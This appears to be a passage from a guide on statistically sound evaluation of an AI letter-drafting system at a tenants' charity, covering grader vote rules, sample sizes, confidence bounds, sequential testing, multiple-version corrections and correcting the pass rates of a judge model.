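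Some researchers keep the distribution of grades instead of settling the disagreement. They record, for example, that three of five graders passed a draft, so they need not assume that it has one right mark. This preserves information that every other method discards. A draft that passes by five votes to none is safer to send than one that passes by three to two, and a reader who disagrees with the evaluator's cutoff can apply another. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the distribution also helps distinguish a judge model that is plainly wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. But a distribution from a handful of graders is rough, and it records graders' mistakes as if they were opinions. Someone also still has to decide whether to send the draft. Several of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought their data was truly ambiguous but needed a single label anyway.

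The last approach is to choose a panel that represents the people affected. It assumes that for some questions the right mark depends on who is asking, or is just whatever those people find acceptable. If tenants find a warning cruel, caseworkers seem to have little standing to outvote them, because the tenants are the ones who have to read it. A panel can also include people whom an ordinary sample of graders would miss, such as tenants who read English with difficulty. But two such tenants can't speak for all of them, and even a panel that represents tenants perfectly will overlook a wrong deadline. Its members will also disagree with each other, so the charity would need one of the other methods as well.

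The charity can use different methods for different disagreements. Caseworkers discuss disputes about facts with the relevant page of the charity's guidance in front of them, because the guidance can settle those. The charity takes a vote on whether a draft is usable overall, since that involves judgement. Tenants read a few dozen drafts, and the charity uses their reactions to word the clarity criterion before it freezes the rubric.

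### Most, all or any

Graders need a rule for combining their votes. Suppose three caseworkers independently grade the same 100 drafts from a trial batch and have already settled their disputes about facts.

| Caseworkers who accept the draft | Drafts |
|---|---|
| All three | 78 |
| Two | 10 |
| One | 6 |
| None | 6 |

| A draft passes if... | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| all three caseworkers accept it | 78% |
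| most of them accept it | 88% |
| any of them accepts it | 94% |

The charity's target is 85%. Based on the same marks on the same drafts, the system's score can be either 78% or 94%. Neither figure allows for chance in which drafts the caseworkers read.

Requiring unanimity is the cautious choice, and it suits a letter that goes out without further checks. But one grader's mistake is then enough to get a good draft rejected. If each of three caseworkers wrongly rejects 5% of perfect drafts, independently of the others, all three will accept only 86% of perfect drafts. With five caseworkers the figure falls to 77%, so the system would look worse just because the charity had added graders. Accepting a draft if any caseworker would send it lets one careless reader approve a bad letter, but it suits a service that can always hand a letter to a colleague who liked it.

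At the charity, one caseworker reads each draft and decides alone, so her own taste determines whether the draft saves her any time. The average of the three caseworkers' pass rates, 86.7% (260 acceptances out of 300), is therefore the figure closest to daily work. The majority rule gives a similar result here, 88%, but it also gives each draft a single verdict and reduces the effect of individual mistakes. The charity chooses the majority rule and also reports the average and the unanimous figure.

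The charity can also save some work by asking for a third mark only when the first two caseworkers disagree, because a third can't change the majority once two agree. In the trial batch, the first two would have disagreed on about 11 drafts, so the caseworkers would have made about 211 marks instead of 300.

Serious errors need a different rule, because two caseworkers shouldn't be able to outvote a third who has found an invented deadline. But if every flag counted automatically, and each caseworker wrongly flagged one sound draft in a hundred, false flags alone would raise the measured rate of serious errors to about 3%, above the 1% limit. So when any caseworker flags a serious error, a caseworker checks the draft against the guidance, and the error counts only if the check confirms it.

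These rules are part of the bar, because "85% of drafts are usable" has no definite meaning until the charity says whose acceptance makes a draft usable. The charity has to write them down, along with the rubric and the pass rule, before it grades the drafts that count, because someone who had already seen 78%, 88% and 94% could find a respectable argument for any of the three. The rules state who grades, how many graders read each draft, how they settle disputes about facts, what a tick for "either" counts as, and how many acceptances make a pass.

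## How many outputs must be checked

Suppose the charity's caseworkers apply the marking rules to drafts for 100 randomly chosen messages and find 90 usable. That is above the 85% target, but the charity has to work out whether 100 drafts are enough to show that the system meets it. For now, assume that the caseworkers' marks are right and that each message comes from a different tenant, since related cases provide less information than unrelated ones.

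In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarizes a February 2026 report, the US standards body NIST warns that evaluators often leave unclear whether they are measuring benchmark accuracy (how well a system does on one fixed set of questions) or generalized accuracy (how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions). The charity wants to know generalized accuracy. Estimates of it have wider confidence intervals, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. In NIST's comparison of language models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

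### Presuming that the system falls short

A hypothesis test starts by assuming the opposite of what the evaluator hopes to show. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test to certify language models. The evaluator assumes that a model's failure rate is at or above the highest tolerable level, and certifies the model only if its results would be very unlikely if that were true.

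The charity therefore presumes that its system misses the bar. The hardest bad system to tell from a good one is right on the edge, with 85% of its drafts usable. The chance that such a system would produce at least 90 usable drafts in 100 is the sum, for every *k* from 90 to 100, of

C(100, *k*) × 0.85^*k* × 0.15^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* drafts pass. The sum is 9.9%. The charity wants 95% confidence, so it accepts at most a 5% chance of being fooled like this, and 90 out of 100 is not enough. This doesn't show that the system is bad. The best estimate of its pass rate is still 90%, but the sample is too small to rule out 85%.

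If caseworkers find 360 usable drafts in 400, the share is again 90%, but a system with a true rate of 85% would do that well only 0.2% of the time, so the charity can reject the presumption.

Repeating the calculation for other presumed pass rates gives the lower bound, which is the rate at which the chance of doing at least as well as the sample is exactly 5%. For 90 passes out of 100 the lower bound is 83.6%, which is below the bar, and for 360 out of 400 it is 87.2%, which is above it. This is the one-sided version of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. An ordinary 95% interval splits the 5% between its two ends, but the charity puts all of it at the lower end because it doesn't mind if the system is better than the sample suggests.

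### The usual shortcut

Many evaluators use a simpler formula that treats the pass rate as if it followed a normal, bell-shaped distribution. If *p* is the share of *n* drafts that pass, the approximate lower bound is

*p* − 1.645 × √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

For 90 out of 100, this gives 85.07%. The charity would have accepted the system by a hair because it used the wrong formula.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the shortcut formula on simulated evaluations with known true pass rates. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If every output passes, even on a test of just 20 questions, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the system never fails. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula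 works with thousands of questions, but decline to name a number at which it becomes safe. They see little reason to risk it when better methods take a line or two of code.

Some statisticians find the exact method somewhat too cautious and prefer an interval that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, or a Bayesian one. Wilson's method gives a lower bound of 84.0% for 90 passes out of 100, which leads to the same verdict. The charity keeps the exact bound because its error rate never exceeds the stated 5%, whatever the true pass rate.

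The Bayesian method starts with a distribution that describes what someone believes about the pass rate before seeing any drafts, and updates it with the results. If every pass rate from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible at the start, then after *S* passes in *N* drafts the updated distribution is

Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*)

If we start with a flat distribution and 90 out of 100 outputs pass, the result is Beta(91, 11), which gives a 90.7% probability that the true pass rate is above 85%. For 360 out of 400 the probability is 99.8%. A manager will probably find these probabilities easier to use than a confidence level. But they depend on the starting distribution, and the flat one assumes that a pass rate of 5% is as likely as one of 90%, which few people believe. Bowyer and colleagues chose it so that the results alone would determine the error bars. Someone who starts with a more optimistic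 distribution has to justify that choice.

### Turning away a good system

The test can lead the charity to accept a bad system or reject a good one. The charity has limited the chance of accepting a bad system to 5%. If it rejects a good one, caseworkers keep writing letters that the system could have drafted. The charity controls the risk of rejecting a good system mainly by choosing how many drafts to check.

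The table shows how many usable drafts the charity would need for a lower bound of at least 85%, and how often a system with a true pass rate of 90% would reach that number.

| Drafts checked | Usable drafts needed | Chance that a 90% system succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47 (94.0%) | 25% |
| 100 | 92 (92.0%) | 32% |
| 200 | 179 (89.5%) | 65% |
| 400 | 353 (88.3%) | 89% |
| 800 | 697 (87.1%) | over 99% |

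An 85% system has at most a 5% chance of passing in every row. Checking a small sample therefore doesn't make a bad system more likely to pass, but it does mean that most good systems fail. A charity that checked 100 drafts would reject this adequate system about two times in three.

The last column is the test's power, which is its chance of accepting a system with a chosen true pass rate. The natural choice is the pass rate of the worst system the charity would be sorry to reject. If that rate is 87%, the charity would need to check about 1,900 drafts for an 80% chance of accepting the system.

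Official guidance advises evaluators to consider how many outputs to check but leaves the number to them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends assessing statistical power when choosing a benchmark and balancing it against the budget. It doesn't cover how to interpret results. NIST's draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers analysing and reporting them. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and it was open for public comment until the end of March 2026.

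### Errors that hardly ever happen

The charity also requires that at most 1% of drafts contain a serious error. It again assumes the worst case, here a rate of exactly 1%. The chance that *n* drafts would then contain no serious error is 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. So if caseworkers check 299 drafts and find no serious error, the charity can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

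If none of *n* outputs fails, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" works because the highest compatible rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which makes *np* close to 3 when *p* is small. For example, if none of 400 drafts fails, the highest compatible rate is about 0.75%.

The rule requires many more outputs as the standard rises. To show that a system succeeds 99.999% of the time, an evaluator would need about 300,000 outputs without a failure. Even very low failure rates matter for systems with many users. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) cites a 99.9441% success rate for GPT-5.2-Thinking on OpenAI's internal safety tests, or more than 500 failures in every million requests.

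A single serious error raises the number of drafts needed from 299 to 473. The charity now has to ask how often a 1% system would make no more than one error, and that chance is

0.99^*n* + *n* × 0.01 × 0.99^(*n* − 1)

The last column of the next table shows how often a system would pass each test if it made a serious error in one draft in 400.

| Serious errors allowed | Drafts needed | Chance that a 0.25% system succeeds |
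|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 47% |
| 1 | 473 | 67% |
| 2 | 628 | 79% |
| 3 | 773 | 87% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 95% |

Suppose the charity's caseworkers found one serious error in their 400 drafts. The observed rate is 0.25%, but the result is compatible with a true rate of up to nearly 1.2%. This part of the bar is therefore unmet, although 360 usable drafts were enough to meet the other part. The sample was large enough for the common failures but too small for the rare ones.

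The requirement is also stricter than it sounds. A system that made serious errors in exactly 1% of its drafts, about as often as the caseworkers do, would fail the test at least 95 times in 100, however many drafts the charity checked. To have a good chance of passing with a number of drafts the charity can realistically check, a system needs a serious-error rate several times lower than the 1% limit.

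### Why not check 73 more?

The table requires 473 drafts when one has a serious error, assuming that the charity decided in advance to check 473 and judge the result once. If it finds one error in 400 drafts and grades another 73 only because it didn't like that result, it gives a bad system a second chance to pass. The combined result therefore doesn't meet the table's requirement, even if the extra 73 drafts contain no serious error.

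This one addition has a small effect. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 1.8% chance of making no errors in 400 drafts, and a 3.5% chance of making one and then none in the next 73. Its total chance of passing is therefore 5.3%, slightly more than the 5% the charity had promised. The bigger problem is that the charity might not have stopped there. If the 73 drafts had contained another error, it could have extended the test to 628 drafts, then to 773. A charity prepared to extend the test five times, up to 1,049 drafts, would accept this bad system about 11% of the time. With no limit on extensions, it would be certain to accept the system eventually.

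Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, call repeatedly checking results and acting on them "peeking". They recommend group sequential tests, which are common in drug trials. The evaluator decides beforehand how many times to look at the results, and demands stronger evidence at each look than a single test would, so that the total chance of a false alarm stays within the limit. The test can then stop as soon as a score is clearly above or below a threshold. They applied the method to 206 models that handle both images and text. Stopping once the confidence interval had narrowed to 2.5 points either side saved 80% of the cost of a full evaluation.

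The charity could have planned something similar by writing down its rule before grading anything. The system would pass if 400 drafts contained no serious error. If they contained exactly one, caseworkers would grade 82 more and pass the system if those contained none. A system that makes serious errors in 1% of drafts would pass under this plan just under 5% of the time. Allowing a second look adds only nine drafts, 482 instead of 473, but the charity has to decide on it before grading starts.

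Newer "anytime-valid" methods let an evaluator stop whenever they like. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes them as betting against a presumption in a game that is fair if the presumption is true. Suppose the charity stakes £1 against the presumption that at least 1% of drafts contain a serious error. Each clean draft multiplies its money by 0.9975 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.0076, and each serious error cuts the money to a quarter. If the true rate is 1%, the charity neither gains nor loses on average, and it has at most a one in 20 chance of ever turning £1 into £20. It can therefore stop and accept the system as soon as it has £20.

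That takes 397 drafts if none has an error and 582 if one does. Being free to stop at any time therefore adds 98 and 109 drafts to the earlier figures of 299 and 473. The multipliers compare how probable each result is at an error rate of 0.25% and at 1%, and the charity must fix those two rates before it starts. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) points out that this kind of bet is equivalent to Abraham Wald's test without the option to stop early and accept the presumption.

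Bayesian methods don't automatically solve the problem, though people often say they do. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, the choice of when to stop collecting data can affect Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, unless specific conditions hold.

The charity planned neither kind of sequential test, so its remaining option is to choose a sample size now and draw a fresh sample. It could check 1,049 new drafts and allow up to five serious errors, without counting the original 400. It has to report both tests, because a bad system with a 5% chance of passing each test will pass at least one almost 10% of the time. To keep the total at 5%, the charity has to make the second test stricter. If two caseworkers each spend three minutes on every draft, checking 1,049 drafts would take about 105 hours of their combined time.

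### Two requirements, or ten versions

The charity has run two tests on its 400 drafts, each with a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a bad system. Making both tests stricter because there are two would be a mistake, since the system has to pass both. A system that produces too few usable drafts will pass the usability test at most 5% of the time, and having to pass the test for serious errors as well can only lower its chance of being accepted. The same reasoning applies to a system that makes too many serious errors, with the two tests swapped.

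Requiring a system to pass both tests means that good systems will often fail. If 90% of a system's drafts were usable and 0.25% contained serious errors, a check of 400 drafts would give it an 89% chance of passing the usability test and a 37% chance of passing the serious-error test, but only about a one-in-three chance of passing both.

A lucky pass is more likely if the charity tries several versions of the system and needs only one to pass. Suppose ten versions differ only in their instructions to the model, and each really produces 85% usable drafts. If the charity tested each on its own sample of 100 messages, the best would score about 90% on average. With samples of 400, each version would have a 3.7% chance of reaching the required 353 usable drafts, but the chance that at least one did would be 31%. The winning version is usually lucky rather than better than the others. *A Methodological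 Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the same warning to researchers who compare several prompts on one set of labelled texts and report the best score.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by the number of versions. With ten versions, each has to pass at 0.5%, so the chances add up to at most 5%. The charity would then need 359 usable drafts in 400 instead of 353. Its actual 360 would be enough for up to 23 versions.

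Outsiders often don't know how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, mention that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on one platform before releasing the best. They calculate how many hidden attempts a developer could have made before a published lead lost statistical support. The answer depends on how alike the variants are, because near-copies succeed and fail together, so one is less likely to come out ahead by luck. In their illustrations, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The Bonferroni correction is valid however closely the variants are related, but it requires more evidence than necessary when they are alike. On one leaderboard, hidden attempts were a minor concern, because Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 claims that a model was better than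 the one ranked just below it lacked statistical support even if the developer had tried only one version.

A correction protects the verdict from luck, but the winning score is still too high. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the "winner's curse" in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. In experiments with 11 models, they found that it could change the conclusion about whether a tuned version was worth deploying. Their method uses one set of results to choose a version and another to measure it. The charity can do this by comparing its ten versions on the development messages and running only the winner on the 400 test messages. It then has one version and one planned test, so it needs no correction, and luck in the first comparison doesn't inflate the final score.

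## Using an AI model as the grader

Two caseworkers who each grade 400 drafts at three minutes a draft spend 40 hours in total. A judge model could grade thousands in an afternoon, but it makes its own mistakes, so the share of drafts it passes differs from the share caseworkers would pass. The charity can measure these mistakes and correct for them, but the correction makes its estimate of the caseworkers' pass rate a good deal less precise.

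### How a judge model reaches a verdict

To grade a draft, a program sends the judge model the tenant's message, the relevant guidance, the draft and the rubric, and asks for a pass or a fail on each criterion. The judge model writes its verdict the way it writes any other text: it calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the program picks one, usually with some randomness. A borderline draft can therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

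*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su et al., 2025) measured how consistently AI judges score the same answer. Twelve judge models rated answers to 5,000 prompts, with ten runs per answer. The most consistent models gave an answer its most common score in only 70 to 80% of runs, and the least consistent did so in 40 to 50%.

The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Some models gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 to the worse answer in each pair, so ties were common. On a five-point scale, one version of Llama scored the better answer higher in 50% of pairs and at least as high in 93%, so it gave both the same score more than 40% of the time.

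All 12 were open-weight models that are now old, and they gave a single overall mark with no reference answer. Current models with narrow criteria are probably more consistent. The charity can check how consistent its judge is by running it five times on the same 50 drafts.

Girrbach and colleagues suggest averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each, instead of drawing one score at random. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score is 7.4 every time. On average, this method picked the better of two answers at least as often as ordinary scoring did, and up to five percentage points more often. It requires a model whose provider reveals the probabilities, and it doesn't correct a judge's consistent bias.

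### Order, length and polish

A judge model that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and average the results. The charity's judge grades one draft at a time, so the charity has more reason to worry that it will favour long or polished drafts.

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) at Meta took well-written computer science papers, removed one section from each, such as the introduction, and had either Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then served as judges and compared each replacement with the original in both orders. They preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

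A rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 helped produce a rubric for each missing section, the model's version scored higher every time. The rubrics tended to list the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section scored well if it squeezed in the whole paper, and an expert lost points for leaving things out on purpose. In early trials without a word limit, models also wrote up to two or three times as much as the original author and tended to score higher for it. A judge with a similar rubric might score a letter that lists all of a tenant's options above one that tells her which form to send today.

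Li and colleagues then had a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics so that the experts' sections would win. On held-back papers, the experts' sections went from 4.2 points behind the model-written sections to as much as 2.8 points ahead. This shows that a rubric can be tuned to favour experts, but not that it measures writing quality, because the researchers selected it for that result. A better sign is that the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for the best-written papers and only 0.37 for the worst.

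Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) counts only 38 human judgements supporting the claim by one of the researchers that "we've solved the AI slop problem". The researchers made all 38 themselves. They preferred a model trained with the new rubrics to the same model before training in 16 of 18 comparisons on sections of their own papers, and in 19 of 20 on stories. They did not compare a model's text with an expert's in any of the 38. Li and colleagues assumed that the experts wrote better, which is plausible for papers chosen for their quality, but no reader checked this without knowing who wrote each text.

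A bias toward model-written text would matter most if the charity used a judge to compare its model-written drafts with caseworkers' own replies, because the bias would favor the drafts. When a judge grades only drafts, the same bias inflates all their grades. The charity can measure that inflation if caseworkers have graded some of the same drafts.

### Small edits to the rubric

People who use judge models often reword the rubric when they see a bad verdict, and keep the new wording if the judge still does well on a benchmark of examples with known answers. *When Rubrics Backfire*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, found that this check isn't enough. Natural-looking edits that preserved a criterion's meaning and the judge's benchmark performance still shifted its preferences in one direction on other kinds of material, where accuracy fell by up to 27.9%. Models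 trained on data labeled by such a judge learned the same bias.

The 27.9% is the worst case, and a typical edit may do much less harm, but the charity can't tell in advance which edits are harmless. Whenever it changes the judge's rubric or the model behind it, it should measure the judge's errors again on drafts like those the judge will grade.

### May the judge replace a caseworker?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed the alternative annotator test to decide whether a judge model can replace human graders. The judge and at least three people should grade the same set of at least 30 items. The evaluator then leaves out each person in turn and checks whether that person or the judge agrees more closely with the remaining people.

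Suppose three caseworkers mark a draft pass, pass and fail, and the judge passes it. If the evaluator leaves out the third caseworker, the judge's mark matches both of the remaining marks and the third caseworker's matches neither, so the judge wins. If the evaluator leaves out the first caseworker, his mark and the judge's each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

Let *J* be the share of drafts on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted caseworker, and *C* the share on which the caseworker does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that caseworker if a significance test supports

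*J* > *C* − ε

where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 if the people are experts, whose time is expensive, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers. The judge passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several tests at once.

The test doesn't need a single correct mark for each draft, and it measures the judge against real colleagues, who also disagree with one another. But it is weak when most items deserve the same mark, as in the charity's trial batch. Of those 100 drafts, the caseworkers accepted 10 by two votes to one and unanimously rejected only 6. A judge that accepted every draft without reading it would do better than a given caseworker on about 3 drafts, worse on 6, and tie on the rest. It would still pass the test, because a deficit of 3 points is well within the allowance of 20.

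The charity could make the test harder by adding more bad drafts. Even so, passing would show only that the judge agrees with caseworkers about as well as they agree with each other. The judge could still be wrong about the share of drafts that should pass, which is what the charity wants to know.

### Correcting the pass rate

The charity needs to know its judge's sensitivity, the share of truly acceptable drafts that it passes, and its specificity, the share of truly unacceptable drafts that it fails. To measure them, the charity runs the judge on a calibration set, which is a set of drafts that caseworkers have already graded. Suppose the set contains 150 acceptable drafts and 50 unacceptable ones. The judge passes 138 of the 150, so its sensitivity is 0.92, and fails 35 of the 50, so its specificity is 0.70.

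The charity then collects 5,000 new messages and has the judge grade a draft for each. The judge passes 4,300, or 86%. Some of these passes are correct and some are mistakes. If θ is the true pass rate, then

judged pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the usable drafts that the judge passes, and the second is the unusable drafts that it passes by mistake. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

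judged pass rate = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for θ gives

true pass rate = (judged pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. For the charity it gives

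(0.86 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.92 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 90.3%

The counts confirm this. If 4,516 of the 5,000 drafts are usable, the judge passes 92% of them (about 4,155) and 30% of the other 484 (about 145), for a total of 4,300.

The true rate is higher than the judged rate here because so many drafts are usable that the judge wrongly fails more drafts than it wrongly passes. This judge would pass 30% of the drafts from a system that wrote only unusable ones, and 92% from a system that wrote only usable ones. It overstates any true rate below about 79% and understates any above it. If two systems' true rates differed by 10 points, their judged rates would differ by only 6.2 points.

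Lee and colleagues simulated a very similar judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the judged rate hardly ever contained the true rate, except where the two rates were close. Intervals around the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

### The price of the correction

The corrected figure is uncertain for three reasons. The 5,000 messages are a sample, and so are the two groups of drafts that gave the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues combine the three. If *p* is the judged pass rate on *n* drafts, *s* is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ usable drafts, and *c* is the specificity measured on *m*₀ unusable drafts, then the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

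[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

With the charity's figures, the square root of this is 3.47 percentage points. The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore 90.3 − 1.645 × 3.47, or about 84.6%, which is below the bar of 85%. The 5,000 machine grades therefore don't meet the bar, although the caseworkers' 400 grades did, with a lower bound of 87.2%.

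More machine grades would hardly help. The existing 5,000 account for only about 5% of the variance, and an unlimited number would raise the lower bound only to 84.8%. About 86% of the variance comes from the judge's sensitivity, which is estimated from 150 drafts. That sample is too small to rule out a true sensitivity of 95% instead of 92%. If it were 95%, the corrected estimate from the same machine grades would be 86%.

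The verdict also depends on the formula. Lee and colleagues recommend a refined interval that adds a few imaginary passes and fails to each count, because this works better in small samples. It gives a lower bound of about 85.1%, just above the bar. Both formulas are reasonable, so the charity has to choose one before it sees the results. If it chose the simpler one, it records that the machine grades do not show that the system meets the bar, and takes the half-point gap as a sign that its calibration set is too small.

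Lee and colleagues also advise on how to divide a calibration set between usable and unusable drafts. If the judge's error rates are small, the best ratio of unusable to usable drafts is roughly

(1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *s*)]

This gives about 0.32 here, or 48 unusable drafts in 200. The charity's 50 is close to that, so a different mix wouldn't help much.

### The same question as a test

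Feng and colleagues leave the judged rate as it is and instead adjust the threshold it must meet. Their method presumes that a system is bad until the evidence shows otherwise. They count a failure as the positive case, so their terms need converting. Their "true positive rate" is the share of unusable drafts that the judge fails, which is the charity's specificity, 0.70. Their "false positive rate" is the share of usable drafts that the judge fails, which is 1 minus the charity's sensitivity, or 0.08.

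The charity tolerates at most 15% unusable drafts. If exactly 15% were unusable, the judge would fail

0.08 + (0.70 − 0.08) × 0.15 = 17.3%

of all drafts. It failed 14%, which looks comfortably lower. But the 17.3% is itself an estimate, so Feng and colleagues subtract a margin that covers the same three sources of uncertainty:

1.645 × √[0.173 × 0.827/5,000 + 0.15² × 0.70 × 0.30/50 + 0.85² × 0.08 × 0.92/150] ≈ 3.6%

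That leaves a critical failure rate of about 13.7%. The judge's 14% is higher, so the system doesn't pass. The simpler lower bound gives the same verdict.

If the charity knew the judge's error rates exactly, only the first term under the square root would remain. The critical rate would be 16.4%, and the system would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they tried, in tests on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of model outputs.

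### When people alone do better

The charity would have done better without the judge. The calibration set took 200 human grades. If caseworkers had instead graded 200 randomly chosen drafts and found the same 90% usable, the charity would have had 180 passes, one more than it needs to clear the bar.

Feng and colleagues prove that their test has more power than human grading alone once the judge is good enough. Lee and colleagues give a simple version of the condition for their own correction. They assume a large random calibration set and an unlimited supply of machine grades. Spending human grades on calibration then gives a more precise result than using them directly if

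θ(1 − θ) > [(1 − θ) × *c*(1 − *c*) + θ × *s*(1 − *s*)] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)²

With a true pass rate of 90%, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is about 0.23 for the charity's judge, so each human grade used for calibration is worth only about 0.4 of a grade given directly to a draft. This judge would not improve on direct human grading at any pass rate.

The table shows how good a judge has to be if its sensitivity and specificity are equal.

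| True pass rate | Sensitivity and specificity needed to beat human grades |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85.4% |
| 90% | 92.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

A better system requires a better judge, because human graders have little to be uncertain about when the system is nearly perfect, but the judge still makes errors. The last row also shows why a judge model can't establish that serious errors occur in at most 1% of drafts. As with the caseworkers' flags, even a few false alarms per hundred drafts would outnumber the real errors, and the charity would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely to subtract them. The judge can still point caseworkers to suspicious drafts.

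Whether current judges are good enough depends on the task. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini met it. Stronger models have appeared since, but people's votes partly reflect taste, which a better model can't remove.

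### Combining both kinds of grade

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human grades differently. It doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It needs a random sample of drafts that both people and the judge have graded, and starts from the human result:

estimate = human pass rate in the sample + λ × (judged rate on all drafts − judged rate in the sample)

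The term in brackets shows whether the sample contained, by chance, easier or harder drafts than usual. In the original method, λ is 1, so the estimate includes the whole difference the judge found. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human result.

The charity can try this on the 400 drafts its caseworkers have already graded, of which 360 were usable. Suppose the judge passes 331 of the usable drafts and 12 of the other 40, for a total of 343 (85.75%), and passes 86% of the 5,000. The next table compares the methods when each can use the same 400 human grades. All the figures use the normal approximation, so the first figure is slightly higher than the exact 87.2%.

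| Method | Distance from estimate to lower bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 2.5 points | 87.5% |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 4.1 points | 86.3% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 2.7 points | 87.5% |
| PPI++, λ = 0.42 | 2.1 points | 88.0% |

Only PPI++ improves on using the caseworkers' grades alone. It makes 400 human grades worth about 540, which would save two caseworkers 14 hours of grading. The gain is modest, but it costs the charity little more than running the judge.

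Feng and colleagues concede that prediction-powered methods usually have more statistical power than their own, but they prefer theirs because it shows how the judge goes wrong. An evaluator who learns that a judge catches only 70% of bad drafts knows what to fix and can compare that judge with others.

Lee and colleagues also object that prediction-powered inference assumes the human-graded sample resembles the drafts under test. The charity's calibration set doesn't, because the charity deliberately included extra bad drafts. The human pass rate in that set is 75% and the judged rate is 76.5%, so with λ = 1 the estimate would be 0.75 + (0.86 − 0.765), or 84.5%. The extra bad drafts alone make this almost 6 points lower than the corrected figure. The correction for sensitivity and specificity avoids this problem because it is based on the judge's separate accuracy rates for usable and unusable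 drafts. It assumes instead that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets.

### Calibration borrowed from another system

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for later versions of a system can go badly wrong, as Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. If the error rates stay the same, the charity could use its 200 calibration drafts for every later version and never pay for human grades again.

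Suppose 90% of the old version's drafts are usable. The judge passes 85.8% of them, which correctly converts back to 90%. The new version writes more smoothly but gets more of the law wrong, and only 85% of its drafts are usable. The smooth style misleads the judge, whose sensitivity on the new drafts is 0.95 and whose specificity is just 0.50. It passes

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 88.25%

of them. With the old calibration, this converts to (0.8825 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 0.62, or 94%. The new version is 5 points worse than the old one but looks 4 points better. The raw grades also put the new version ahead, but by only 2.45 points, so the correction has made the mistake larger.

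This happens because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, known as Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0. The charity's judge has a J of 0.62 on the old drafts, so any mismatch in its error rates grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.62, or about 1.6. With a J of 0.3, the mismatch would more than triple.

Fiedler found a reversal in real data. He had two judge models mark answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key, so he knew which answers were right. The judges did about equally well on both models' answers in mathematics, but in biology they did better on one model's answers than on the other's.

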